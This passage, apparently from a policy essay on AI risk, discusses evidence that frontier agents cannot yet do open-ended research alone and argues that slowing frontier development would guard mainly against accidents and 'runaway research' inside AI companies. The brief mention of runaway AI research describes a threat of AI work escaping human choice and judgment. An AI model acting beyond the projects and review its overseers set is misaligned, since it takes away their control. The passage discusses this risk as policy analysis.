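On that last danger, Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. This is good evidence that AI could not yet do open-ended research alone. It is consistent with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed, because people there still choose the projects and judge the results.

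Slowing frontier development would therefore help most against accidents and runaway research inside AI companies. It would help much less against cyberattacks and other misuse unless someone used the extra time to build defenses. A government could start by paying software maintainers to fix the backlog of known flaws, which would require neither China's agreement nor a way to measure frontier capability.
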